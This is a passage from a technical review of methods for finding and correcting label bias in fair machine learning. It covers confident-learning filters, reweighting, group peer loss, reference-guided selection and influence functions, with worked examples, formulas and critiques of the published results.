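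| Adult, 40% one-sided | 21.48 / 0.16 | 17.53 / 0.10 | 18.72 / 0.11 | 17.46 / 0.09 |
| COMPAS, 20% symmetric | 32.69 / 0.20 | 34.21 / 0.15 | 44.88 / 0.18 | 30.75 / 0.15 |
| COMPAS, 40% one-sided | 32.08 / 0.19 | 41.16 / 0.04 | 41.44 / 0.08 | 30.06 / 0.16 |
| Law School, 20% symmetric | 15.49 / 0.28 | 9.54 / 0.05 | 10.44 / 0.06 | 9.09 / 0.05 |
| Law School, 40% one-sided | 22.32 / 0.31 | 9.39 / 0.01 | 11.00 / 0.06 | 9.23 / 0.08 |
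| Credit, 20% symmetric | 21.10 / 0.04 | 19.58 / 0.02 | 21.70 / 0.02 | 19.13 / 0.01 |
| Credit, 40% one-sided | 20.27 / 0.02 | 21.39 / 0.02 | 20.80 / 0.02 | 18.93 / 0.01 |

The filter had the lowest error in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset, pattern and rate. Its gap was smaller than that of ordinary confident learning in 15 combinations and equal in the other. This is fairly strong evidence that the filter improves on the group-blind version.

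The comparison includes no model trained on the unfiltered data, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted filter is better than no filter. With 20% one-sided flips on Adult, which change less than 1% of the labels, ordinary confident learning had an error of 19.70% and the adjusted filter 17.76%. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) reports 14.15% for a plain logistic regression on Adult with no flips. The models and data preparation differ, but so few wrong labels can hardly account for a difference of more than three points. On this dataset, the filter probably reduced accuracy more than the planted errors alone would have.

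The results also don't show which part of the design helps. Zhang and colleagues did not compare using two models with using one, and they compared ordinary and truncated averages only on synthetic data. There, with 40% symmetric flips, truncation cut the error from 3.60% to 0.91%, while the gap was close to zero either way. On data this easy to predict, lower thresholds mostly lead to more deletions, so the gain may come from catching more wrong labels rather than from sparing correct ones.

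### Where the filter is less fair than its rivals

The filter had a smaller gap than reweighting in six of the 16 combinations, a larger gap in six and the same gap in four. The contrast is sharpest on COMPAS with 40% one-sided flips, where the filter had a lower error than reweighting (30.06% versus 41.16%) but a larger gap (0.16 versus 0.04).

The apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness reflects the different goals of the two methods. On COMPAS without flipped labels, Jiang and Nachum's plain logistic regression had 31.49% error and a large equal opportunity gap (0.24 by their measure, which compares each group with the whole population). The filter returned the model to about that accuracy, but also restored much of the disparity in the original labels. Reweighting kept narrowing the gap between groups regardless of the original labels. Part of its small gap may also come from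 weak predictions. About 45% of the people in this version of COMPAS reoffended according to its records, so a model that predicted that no one would reoffend would have about 45% error and no gap.

On COMPAS with symmetric flips, LongReMix had the smallest equal opportunity gap of the methods compared (0.09), because it predicted the negative outcome for most people. Its error was above 40%, and its demographic parity gap was at least 0.13, compared with at most 0.05 for the filter.

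On Law School with one-sided flips, reweighting did better than the filter. Its gap was 0.01, against 0.07 or 0.08 for the filter, and their errors differed by less than the filter's own variation between runs. On Adult with 20% one-sided flips, reweighting was more accurate (16.36% error against 17.76%), but the filter had the smaller gap (0.07 against 0.13). How the two methods compare on accuracy and fairness therefore depends on the dataset.

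### Changing weights instead of deleting

In the hiring records, even a perfect filter leaves group B with only 44% positives, when the truth is 50%. Reweighting can reach 50% without identifying a single wrong label. Jiang and Nachum assume that the labeller tries to be accurate and departs from the true labels only as far as the prejudice requires. If the bias lowers one group's rate of positives, this implies that everyone in that group has their odds of a positive label reduced by the same factor, $e^{\lambda}$. Training can undo it by giving the group's examples the weights

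$$w_{\text{positive}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

while everyone else keeps a weight of one half. To find λ for demographic parity, the algorithm starts at zero, trains a model, raises λ if the model accepts the group less often than the population as a whole, and retrains. For the hiring records, λ is about 0.41. Group B's positives then get 0.6 and its negatives 0.4, the same ratio of 1.5 as in Blum and Stangl's reweighting.

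Most experiments flip labels at random, which doesn't fit the assumption. If a manager rejects 20% of qualified applicants at random, a 90% chance of a positive label becomes 72%, which divides the odds by 3.5. A 10% chance becomes 8%, which divides the odds by only 1.3. No single λ corrects both, so the experiments by Zhang and colleagues put reweighting at some disadvantage.

Reweighting also requires information about the overall distribution of the true labels. Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to "2". Plain training was then right on 88.18% of the test digits and reweighting on 96.16%, close to the 97.85% of a model trained on true labels. But they had specified in the algorithm that a tenth of the digits should be 2s. For demographic groups, the corresponding assumption is that the true rates are equal, and the method can do damage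 if they aren't. On a dataset of crime in US communities, enforcing demographic parity raised the error from 11.62% to 30.06%. Jiang and Nachum measured this error against the recorded labels, so it is unknown how much of the increase was real.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *IFFair* (2025). *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that reweighting can move errors onto smaller groups with a higher true rate of positives. The paper adds that reweighting may correct harm where the labels undercount a group's true cases, as happens when doctors test some groups less often.

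Group peer loss, from Wang and colleagues, needs the error rates of each group instead of equal true rates. It pairs each example with two others drawn at random from the same group, takes the features of one and the label of the other, and subtracts the loss on this mismatched pair:

$$\ell_{\text{gp}} = \frac{1}{\Delta_g}\Big(\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x_{i_1}),\tilde y_{i_2}\big)\Big)$$

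Here $\Delta_g$ is 1 minus the sum of the group's two error rates. The subtraction penalises a model that agrees with labels regardless of the features, and the division gives more weight to a group with noisier labels. In the hiring records, Δ is 1 for group A and 0.8 for group B, so each B example counts 1.25 times as much as an A example. Wang and colleagues estimate the rates with confident learning, using separate thresholds for each group. A filter would use the resulting flags to choose which examples to delete, but this method uses them only to estimate how common errors are, so a few mistaken flags matter less.

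They combined group peer loss with an equalized odds constraint and tested it on Adult with very heavy noise, flipping 15% to 55% of the labels in each combination of group and label. The gap fell from 8.4 points to 1.7, while accuracy fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.1%. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 18 points for group peer loss on Adult under much lighter noise, but they may have used the loss without the constraint. If so, their comparison understates what the full method can do.

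Wang and colleagues also ran the method on data with no planted errors. On Adult, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.2% and the gap rose from 0.5 points to 3.8. On COMPAS arrest data, accuracy barely changed and the gap fell from 4.5 points to 1.9. They suggest that the arrest labels contain more human bias than Adult's, which is possible, but a smaller gap measured on the recorded labels doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

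All of these tests flip labels at random within a group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studied a more realistic pattern, in which doctors decide whom to test based partly on symptoms and partly on group, and the records count every untested patient as healthy. Models were scored on how often they ranked a sick patient above a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of the patients, a model trained on the raw records scored 0.657, and using SELF, a filter that looks for suspicious labels, raised this only to 0.677. Deleting every untested patient gave a score of 0.815, even though it removed three quarters of the patients, most of whom were correctly recorded as healthy. Chang and Wiens's own method, which keeps the untested patients but replaces their labels with estimated probabilities, scored 0.787 with a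 smaller difference between groups.

The order of the methods changed on hospital data about sepsis, where the paper's method ranked patients better than training on only tested patients did. Group peer loss had the smallest median difference between groups of the methods compared, but its accuracy varied widely with the doctors' testing policy. In both settings, a record of which labels someone had checked helped most, and a filter that uses only scores doesn't use that record.

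### Correcting labels

*Fair-OBNC* trains an ensemble (a set of models that vote) and lists the examples whose recorded label differs from the ensemble's prediction. It works through the list starting with the most confident predictions, and changes a label only if that moves the rate of positives in the example's group towards the rate for the whole dataset. It stops when the rates are close enough.

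That target is a problem when the bias is one-sided. In the hiring records, 47% of all applicants have a positive label, down from 50% before the manager's errors. With no tolerance for a difference between groups, the method would correct 21 of group B's 30 wrong labels and leave nine. It would also try to remove 21 positive labels from group A, where all the positive labels are correct. If the ensemble agrees with group A's labels, the method finds none to change, but a less accurate ensemble will mark some of them as wrong.

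The experiments used applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, and split the applicants at age 50. The researchers shuffled the ages so that the groups were identical apart from the planted errors, then flipped labels only among the older applicants. When they marked 20% of that group's legitimate applications as fraud, *Fair-OBNC* reduced the share to 11.3%. It also marked 3.8% of the younger group's legitimate applications as fraud, though all of those labels had been correct. Overall, 92.4% of the labels were correct afterwards, compared with about 90% before correction.

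The opposite flips, which relabeled 20% of the older group's fraud cases as legitimate, are closer to the hiring example because they turn positive labels into negative ones. The method repaired almost none of these errors, leaving 19.4% of the older group's fraud cases mislabeled. It also mislabeled 6.4% of the younger group's fraud cases, which had started with no errors. These figures are averages over 50 random settings of the method, and a well-chosen setting might do better.

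*GFLC*, from June 2025, uses the same rule for how many labels to change but chooses them differently. It links each example to its 10 nearest neighbours, strengthens the links inside tight clusters and weakens those between clusters, and gives each example the score

$$0.2\,(1 - M_i) + 0.6\,L_i + 0.2\,\Delta\text{DP}_i$$

$L_i$ is high when strongly linked neighbours have the other label, $\Delta\text{DP}_i$ measures how much a change would even out the groups, and $M_i$ is the model's confidence. The method therefore favours examples about which the model is unsure, whereas *Fair-OBNC* starts with those where a confident prediction differs from the label.

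On the same bank data with 20% of the older group's labels flipped, models trained on *GFLC*'s corrections ranked a fraudulent application above a legitimate one 79.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% for *Fair-OBNC*. They also flagged the two age groups at nearly equal rates at every cut-off, while models trained on *Fair-OBNC*'s corrections did not. But *GFLC* ran with one fixed configuration, while the *Fair-OBNC* figures are averages over 50 random configurations, including bad ones. The paper doesn't report how many labels *GFLC* restored. Shuffling the ages also made the groups' true fraud rates equal, so neither study could show what happens when a method evens out a real difference.

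### What the tests take for granted

Zhang and colleagues treat the labels in each dataset as true before they flip any. COMPAS records who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, while some US states have imprisoned Black men on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. If policing shaped the COMPAS labels in the same way, the filter's error was low partly because it restored labels that were already biased. Reweighting's 41.16% error would then overstate its mistakes, but we can't tell by how much without better labels.

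A second weakness is that Zhang and colleagues tuned the filter's settings on a tenth of the training data, with the planted errors still in it. Suppose 80% of the B applicants with a certain kind of résumé are qualified, and the manager marks down 40% of those. Only 48% then have a positive label, so on the validation data a model that rejects them all looks slightly better than one that accepts them all. Tuning would therefore favour settings that leave the bias in place. *Fair-OBNC* averaged over 50 settings because of doubts that anyone could pick the best one from noisy labels.

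The filter also needs enough data to train a decent model on each group. The smallest group in these tests had 3,307 people, so the tests don't show how well the filter works for a group of 300. Because one model's flag is enough to delete an example, a poor model of the minority can also hurt the majority. If model B is confidently wrong about 10% of group A's examples, the filter deletes them, however good model A is.

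Zhang and colleagues report only an overall error rate, but the size of the improvement on Adult with 20% symmetric flips suggests that men probably gained as well as women. Error was 6.86 points lower than with ordinary confident learning, and women make up 32% of the data. If men had gained nothing, the error for women would have had to fall by 21 points, so ordinary confident learning would have been wrong about at least 21% of them. That seems unlikely, because only about 11% of the women have high incomes, and a model that predicts a low income for all of them would be wrong about half as often. A gain for men also fits with where the errors were planted, since more than nine in ten were in men's labels.

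## Experiments with planted errors: filters guided by a trusted reference

Most of the filters so far must identify wrong labels using only the biased records. The hiring records don't show whether group B's lower rate of positive labels is due to the manager's labelling or the applicants' qualifications. Suppose a careful second reviewer re-examines 50 of the 180 B applicants recorded as unqualified, and 50 A applicants with the same label. She will find about eight wrong labels in group B and none in group A. With a sample this small, the true error rate in group B could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, but the result is enough to show that the labelling was biased.

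Her 100 checked labels are a reference set, a small set of trusted examples that a filter can use to evaluate the rest. Some methods use a substitute, such as a model trained elsewhere.

### Reducible holdout loss

A wrong label and an unusual but correct example both have a high loss, so trimming doesn't separate them. A second model trained on trusted labels often can, because it should fit the unusual example better than the wrong label. Mindermann and colleagues built a selection score on this idea in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to label bias in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*.

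To derive the score, let $D$ be the data that the model has already learned from and $R$ a trusted set. The best example to add next is the one that most raises the probability the model gives to the labels in $R$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(R \mid D, (x,\tilde y)) = p(R \mid D)\;\frac{p(\tilde y \mid x, D, R)}{p(\tilde y \mid x, D)}$$

The factor $p(R \mid D)$ is the same for every candidate, so only the fraction matters. Its numerator requires a model trained on both $D$ and $R$, which would need constant retraining, so the method uses a model trained on $R$ alone. Taking logarithms gives the reducible holdout loss:

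$$\text{score} = \ell(\tilde y \mid x, D) - \ell(\tilde y \mid x, R)$$

This is the current model's loss on the recorded label minus the reference model's loss on it. Zhang and colleagues avoid needing trusted labels by using a zero-shot predictor, a pretrained model that can do a task without training on it. They use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They also multiply the reference loss by a number α between 0 and 1.

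The table shows a batch of five applicants, with α set to 1. It lists the probability that each model assigns to the recorded label.

| Applicant | Recorded as | Current model | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical qualified A | qualified | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Borderline A | unqualified | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Typical unqualified B | unqualified | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.51 − 0.16 = 0.35 |
| Qualified B with an unusual career | qualified | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.39 − 0.36 = 1.03 |
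| Qualified B whom the manager marked down | unqualified | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 − 2.30 = −1.10 |

If the filter keeps two of the five, it keeps the applicant with the unusual career and the typical unqualified B applicant, both correctly labelled. Trimming would have deleted the applicant with the unusual career first. The filter drops the typical qualified A applicant, even though her label is correct, because the model has nothing left to learn from her.

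The result depends on α. At 0.1, the lowest value Zhang and colleagues tried, the reference has little effect. The wrong label then scores 0.97, second only to the unusual career, and the filter keeps it.

### Correcting a biased reference

CLIP may have biases of its own, so the method adjusts its loss. From CLIP's loss on the recorded label, it subtracts γ times the average loss CLIP would have if the label were drawn at random from the other group:

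$$\ell(\tilde y \mid x, R) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{other group}}\big[\ell(Y \mid x, R)\big]$$

The idea comes from peer loss, the method behind Wang and colleagues' group peer loss. But the score subtracts the reference loss, so substituting this expression turns the cross-group term into a bonus. The bonus is largest for people whose reference predictions fit the other group's labels worst. In the hiring records, the average cross-group loss is 1.42 for an A applicant whom the reference gives a 0.9 chance of being qualified, and 0.98 for one with a 0.1 chance. For B applicants it is 1.20 in both cases. The filter would therefore tend to keep group A's apparently qualified applicants, which widens the gap in the kept data.

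The final formula in the paper reverses both signs. It subtracts the cross-group term, which pushes the groups together, but adds the reference loss with weight 1 − α. With α at 0.5 and the cross-group term left out, the marked-down applicant would score 2.36 and the one with the unusual career 1.56, so the filter would rank the wrong label higher. The experiments probably subtracted both terms, which would explain why the method kept a smaller share of wrong labels than random selection did and why the parity gap tended to fall as γ rose.

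### Results with CLIP as the reference

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of photographs. In LFW+a, the model predicts a person's gender and the groups are people with and without wavy hair. In CelebA, it predicts whether someone is wearing heavy makeup and the groups are men and women. The researchers planted 20% or 40% symmetric label bias, kept 32 of every 320 images and ran each experiment three times. The table gives accuracy, followed by the demographic parity gap.

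| Dataset and bias | CLIP alone | Random selection | Reducible holdout loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, 20% | 90.8% / 0.11 | 89.0% / 0.03 | 89.5% / 0.06 | 90.9% / 0.01 |
| LFW+a, 40% | 83.2% / 0.21 | 79.8% / 0.07 | 83.9% / 0.08 | 88.7% / 0.04 |
| CelebA, 20% | 62.2% / 0.60 | 82.0% / 0.29 | 80.5% / 0.22 | 86.5% / 0.21 |
| CelebA, 40% | 61.6% / 0.61 | 81.0% / 0.31 | 79.7% / 0.28 | 85.2% / 0.20 |

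The full method had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in all four rows. After selection, it resamples the data to even out the groups' shares of each label. Without resampling, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points but was still higher than with random selection in every row.

The results for equal opportunity are weaker. On CelebA, the full method left gaps of 0.38 and 0.35, slightly larger than CLIP's 0.32 and 0.33. Demographic parity is also a doubtful goal on CelebA, because women wear heavy makeup far more often than men and a perfect classifier would therefore have a large parity gap. The derivation assumes that true labels do not depend on the group, which is false for makeup.

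CLIP's accuracy on LFW+a fell from 90.8% to 83.2% when the bias doubled, even though flipped training labels should not affect a model that has not trained on the data. Flipped test labels can't fully explain the drop, because CLIP's demographic parity gap also rose, from 0.11 to 0.21, and that gap depends only on predictions. Either the test images changed or the researchers fitted part of the predictor to the biased labels. In the second case, CLIP was not independent of the label errors it was supposed to reveal.

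The quality of the reference also seems to have mattered surprisingly little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their version of CLIP on CelebA with a predictor that was only 55% accurate at 20% bias and 52% at 40%, the resulting models still reached 86.4% and 84.5% accuracy. They interpret this as robustness, but much of the gain could also come from another part of the method. A test with a random reference would have shown which explanation was right. Their paper, like most in this literature, does not report accuracy by group.

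### Learning weights from a small fair dataset

Fair-BADS, published in November 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, learns from a reference set directly. For each group, it looks for model parameters θ and example weights $w$ that make the following total small:

$$\sum_{i}\sigma(w_i)\,\ell_\theta(x_i,\tilde y_i)\;+\sum_{j\in R}\ell_\theta(x_j,y_j)\;+\Big(\sum_i \sigma(w_i)-\beta N\Big)^2$$

The function σ maps each $w_i$ to a weight between 0 and 1. The first sum is the weighted loss on the group's training data, the second is the loss on the reference set $R$, and the last term keeps the average weight near a target β. The loss on $R$ trains the model to fit the trusted labels. Training examples that contradict the model then have high losses, and the easiest way to reduce the total is to lower their weights. A correct but unusual example also loses weight unless the reference set contains something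 like it, and the reducible holdout loss has the same weakness.

The method keeps 20 candidate solutions for each group, pushes them apart to keep them varied, and pulls them towards the common centre described earlier. The three versions of Fair-BADS measure distance from the centre differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that staying close to the centre limits the difference between the groups' losses, except for a part that reflects how much harder one group is than another for the same model. That part disappears only if some model serves every group equally well.

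The table compares plain training with the version based on Wasserstein distance, which the paper describes as the best overall. The models predicted gender from photographs, and the groups were defined by race in UTKFace and FairFace and by heavy makeup in LFW-A. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Dataset and bias | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
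| UTKFace, 20% | 84.8% → 85.1% | 0.062 → 0.062 | 0.088 → 0.116 |
| UTKFace, 40% | 77.0% → 78.7% | 0.252 → 0.219 | 0.291 → 0.309 |
| LFW-A, 20% | 88.4% → 90.2% | 0.142 → 0.129 | 0.041 → 0.042 |
| LFW-A, 40% | 82.1% → 85.9% | 0.273 → 0.162 | 0.192 → 0.052 |
| FairFace, 20% | 71.6% → 71.8% | 0.170 → 0.140 | 0.198 → 0.165 |
| FairFace, 40% | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.392 → 0.341 | 0.402 → 0.350 |

On LFW-A with 40% bias, the improvement is large on all three measures. On UTKFace with 20% bias there is none. Accuracy differed by less than the spread between runs, and the equal opportunity gap was larger than with plain training. The increase of 0.028 is about the size of plain training's own spread, so it doesn't prove that Fair-BADS did harm, but the other two versions had even larger gaps, 0.132 and 0.286. (The last figure is also the one printed for that version at 40% bias, so it may be a misprint.)

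Zhang and colleagues report that Fair-BADS did significantly better on UTKFace than BADS, an earlier method that learns weights without the fairness component. But at 20% bias, BADS was 81.6% accurate, much less accurate than plain training, so beating it doesn't show that filtering was worthwhile.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the reference set contributes to the results. It sets β to 0.005. If β is the target average weight, as the formula implies, 10,000 training images have a combined weight of about 50, and a reference set of 100 images would count twice as much. The paper doesn't give the size of the reference set or results for a model trained on that set alone.

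When no reference set is available, Fair-BADS can use CLIP's predictions on 1% of the training images. On LFW-A with 40% bias, this gave 84.7% accuracy and an equal opportunity gap of 0.095, still much better than plain training. At 20% bias, however, the gap was 0.049, larger than the 0.041 from plain training, which contradicts the paper's statement that this version beat every baseline on accuracy and fairness.

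By the end of training, the two groups had almost the same distribution of weights. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of unbiased selection. But if most of the wrong labels are in one group, a filter that finds them should give that group more low weights. Fair-BADS doesn't cap the groups' shares, but the shared centre and the common target for the average weight may have a similar effect.

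### How one example changes a gap

Influence methods start from the fairness gap and work back to individual examples. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show exactly how much each one matters, but this takes far too long for a large dataset. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. If $F$ is the gap measured on a reference set, deleting example $i$ changes it by approximately

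$$\Delta F_i \approx \nabla F(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

At the end of training, the gradients of the examples' losses, $\nabla \ell_i$, sum to zero. Deleting example $i$ upsets this balance and shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The dot product of this shift with $\nabla F$, the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters, estimates how much the gap changes. This requires a gap that varies smoothly with the parameters, so researchers compute it from average scores or losses instead of yes-or-no decisions.

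Suppose the 150 qualified B applicants in the hiring records have identical résumés. Of their labels, 120 are positive and 30 are wrongly negative, so the model gives each of them a score of 0.8. Qualified A applicants get 1, so the gap in average scores is 0.2. Let θ be the log-odds of the B applicants' score.

- A negative label has a gradient of 0.8 and a positive one −0.2. The second derivatives add up to 150 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 24.
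- The gap falls by 0.16 for each unit increase in θ.
- Deleting one wrong label changes the gap by about −0.16 × 0.8 / 24 = −0.0053. Retraining gives −0.0054.
- Deleting one correct positive label changes it by about +0.0013.
- Correcting a wrong label to positive changes it by about −0.0067, more than deleting it does.

The estimates are less reliable for many deletions at once. The scores of all 30 wrong labels add up to a predicted fall of 0.16 in the gap, but retraining without them reduces it by 0.20, to zero.

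An influence score also doesn't show whether a label is wrong. If the 30 negative labels were right because only 120 of these applicants were qualified, the records, the model and the scores would all be the same. Trusted labels can distinguish the two cases. If the negative labels were right, the trusted labels would show that 80% of applicants with this résumé are qualified, and deleting the 30 records would worsen the model's predictions on the reference set.

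### Fairness at no utility cost

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, use two influence scores for each training example. One estimates the effect of deleting it on the fairness gap and the other the effect on the total loss, both measured on a validation set. A linear program then looks for the smallest total amount of deletion that closes the gap without raising the loss:

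$$\min_{0\le w_i\le 1}\ \sum_i w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\Delta F_i = -F,\qquad \sum_i w_i\,\Delta L_i \le 0$$

Here $w_i = 1$ deletes an example and a smaller value reduces its weight. If no solution exists, the method minimizes the gap within a limit on the total amount deleted. Li and Liu adjust the two constraints by trial and error on the validation set, because the estimates are less accurate when many examples are removed at once. In one check on Adult, they removed 250 examples at a time, and the predicted and actual effects were still highly correlated, but the errors were larger than for single examples.

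Under their theorem, some reweighting reduces the gap without raising the validation loss, provided the gap can still improve and the gradients satisfy mild conditions. But the theorem applies only to the linear estimates, which describe small changes, so it doesn't show that a large gap can be closed without raising the loss. For the B applicants above, moving the score from the best fit of 0.80 to 0.81 raises the average loss on the recorded labels by only 0.0003, while moving it to 0.95 raises the loss by 0.14.

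In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and two smaller datasets, the method usually narrowed the gap while accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. In a few cases accuracy fell a little. Li and Liu acknowledge that demographic parity cannot be achieved without losing some accuracy when the groups' true rates differ.

The main difficulty is that the validation and test sets come from the same records as the training data. Li and Liu suspect that wrong labels cause the unfairness, but they planted no errors in these comparisons and had no clean labels. As the hiring example showed, a model that corrects label bias can lose accuracy on biased labels. "No utility cost" therefore refers only to accuracy on the recorded labels, and accuracy on clean labels could be better or worse.

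Later work has kept the same approach. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses influence scores to choose which training examples to drop, then estimates the new model without retraining. *IFFair* (December 2025) gives examples weights that reduce the difference in influence between groups. In tests on seven datasets, it achieved a better balance than earlier preprocessing methods for 12 pairings of a fairness measure with a utility measure.

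### Removing biased data without trusted labels

Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, replace the reference set with a rule that two people who differ only in sex or race should get the same decision. They generate many such pairs of artificial people and find those that the model treats differently. For each of these pairs, they assume that the less confident decision is the unfair one. They then use influence functions to rank the training examples by how much they contributed to those unfair decisions. The method deletes the top 1%, retrains the model, and repeats until unequal treatment stops falling.

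The worked example has seven loan decisions. Row 2 is a Black applicant with a high income who was denied a loan, although every white applicant with a high income got one. A model trained on all seven rows treated the two members of a pair differently in 181 of 700 artificial pairs, or 26%. Deleting row 2 reduced this to a single pair. The next row in the ranking was a Black applicant with a high income who did get a loan, which is the kind of example the model needs. Deleting that row as well raised the rate to 16%. The stopping rule avoided this mistake, but the ranking had still put a correct decision second.

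Verma and colleagues trained 240 models for each of eight prediction tasks from real data. When they chose the most accurate model for each task, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 84% for training on all the data. Average unequal treatment of the artificial pairs fell from 5.8% to almost zero.

The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they seem, because Verma and colleagues also removed test examples that their own method had flagged. The flags used to filter each model's test set came from other models of the same kind. All the methods were tested on the same reduced set, so the comparison favours whichever method agrees most with the flags. On the recidivism data, this produced an accuracy of 100%. Logistic regression reached only about 68% on a version of the same data in the *FairBatch* experiments, and nobody can predict reoffending perfectly from a few facts about a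 person's record. The perfect score probably means the filter had removed the cases its models could not predict.

A simpler method, removing the sex attribute from the data, achieves much of the filter's fairness gain. A model that never sees a person's sex must treat two people who differ only in sex alike, so this method also brought unequal treatment to zero. When Verma and colleagues chose the least discriminatory model for each task, filtering and removing the attribute both gave an average demographic parity gap of 13 points, compared with 21 for plain training. In a second experiment, where the paired people could also differ slightly in age, income and other numeric attributes, unequal treatment was lower with the filter (0.65%) than with the attribute removed (1.2%).

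The filter improved demographic parity on average but not on every task, although the paper also states that it always did. Among the least discriminatory models, the parity gap grew on three of the eight tasks, and on German Credit, where the groups are men and women, it rose from 1.6 to 9.8 points.

### Finding and correcting wrong labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested whether influence scores find wrong labels. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels in several datasets and ranked the examples by their estimated influence on calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The share of flipped labels among the top 50 examples was 10% to 40% higher than with other rankings.

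Ranking by loss worked badly. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the wrong labels, which leaves those labels with a low loss. Trimming could fail for the same reason, because it depends on stopping before the model memorises wrong labels. But 50 examples are a tiny part of the data. One of their datasets has almost 200,000 people, so a 20% error rate means tens of thousands of wrong labels, and good results in the top 50 are weak evidence about the rest of the list.

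They also tried correcting labels automatically. With 20% of the labels flipped, they reversed the labels of the 20% of examples with the highest influence and trained a logistic regression for one more pass through the data. Calibration improved for every group, and the smallest group improved the most.

The most worrying result is that methods designed to tolerate label errors during training can cope well on average while the smaller group's calibration still suffers. Adebayo and colleagues made a two-group version of CIFAR-10 by inverting some of the images, so that 30% belonged to the minority. They tested three noise-aware methods with increasing numbers of flipped labels. The majority's calibration held up until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's was sensitive even at low error rates.

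All of these flips were uniformly random, so both groups had the same error rate and there was no label bias. The minority still suffered more, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that it had too few correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones. They did not test what happens when the minority also has a higher error rate.

### Small references and biased ones

A small reference set gives an imprecise estimate of a fairness gap. Li and Liu used a validation set of 200 people for German Credit, grouped by age. In these records, about 64% of the disadvantaged group and 74% of the advantaged group have good credit. If 30% of the 200 were in the disadvantaged group, the equal opportunity gap would be estimated from about 39 people in that group and 104 in the other. For a model that correctly identifies 80% of people with good credit, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. If the true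 gap is zero but the validation set happens to show 10 points, a filter that closes the measured gap will create a real gap of about 10 points in the opposite direction. Adult's validation set has 7,540 people, which reduces the margin to about five points, still too large to detect the small differences that many papers report.

Errors in the reference labels add to this. Adebayo and colleagues flipped test labels without changing the model and found that measured calibration changed more for the minority group than for the majority on every dataset. On census income data, a 10% error rate in the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

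The effect of a biased reference set depends on the method. If the reference set for the hiring records is large but labelled by the same manager, the reference model gives every qualified B applicant the same 0.8 as the current model. The two models' losses are then equal, so everyone's reducible holdout loss is zero and the filter cannot pick out the 30 wrong labels. FR-Train probably lost accuracy on COMPAS for a similar reason.

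Influence scores for equal opportunity can still work under this kind of bias. As in Blum and Stangl's theory, if the errors are one-sided and random, the B applicants still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of all qualified B applicants. The measured gap is therefore still 0.2, and deleting wrong labels still reduces it. But a constraint on the loss, like Li and Liu's, would discourage large corrections, because accuracy would be measured as agreement with the manager.

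A reference model with its own bias can do more harm than one that copies the training labels. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a qualified B applicant a 0.4 chance of being qualified. Its loss is then 0.92 for the correct label and 0.51 for the wrong one. If the current model assigns her a 0.5 chance, the reducible holdout loss at α = 1 is −0.22 with the correct label and 0.18 with the wrong one, so the filter is more likely to keep her record if the manager labeled her unqualified.

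## Tests on real data where better labels exist

People rarely make labelling mistakes at random. Suppose a dataset contains 100 hateful posts about one group, 60 with open insults and 40 with coded ones. Annotators recognise all the open insults but miss 40% of the coded ones, so 16 hateful posts are labelled "not hateful". An experimenter imitating this would probably flip 16 of the 100 labels at random. A model that can tell hateful posts from harmless ones would then give every hateful post a score of 0.84. Confident learning uses the average score of the posts labelled hateful as its threshold, which here is also 0.84, so it would flag all 16 wrong labels. With the annotators' real errors, the model gives open insults a score of 1 and coded ones 0.6. The threshold rises to about 0.89, and confident learning flags none of the wrong labels.

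When experimenters plant label errors, they choose how many to add and in which direction. A dataset with both ordinary and more careful labels instead contains the mistakes people actually made. Researchers count an ordinary label as wrong if the careful one contradicts it, so mistakes in the careful labels make the results less reliable.

### Decoupled confident learning

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, tested a filter on a dataset of this kind. Their method, DeCoLe, runs confident learning separately within each group:

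1. Train one classifier per group on that group's examples alone. As in ordinary confident learning, score each example with a model that did not train on it.
2. In each group, average the predicted probability of a positive label over the examples recorded as positive. This is the group's positive threshold, $t^+_g$.
3. Average the same probability over the examples recorded as negative. This is the negative threshold, $t^-_g$.
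4. Delete every recorded negative with a probability of at least $t^+_g$ and every recorded positive with a probability of at most $t^-_g$.

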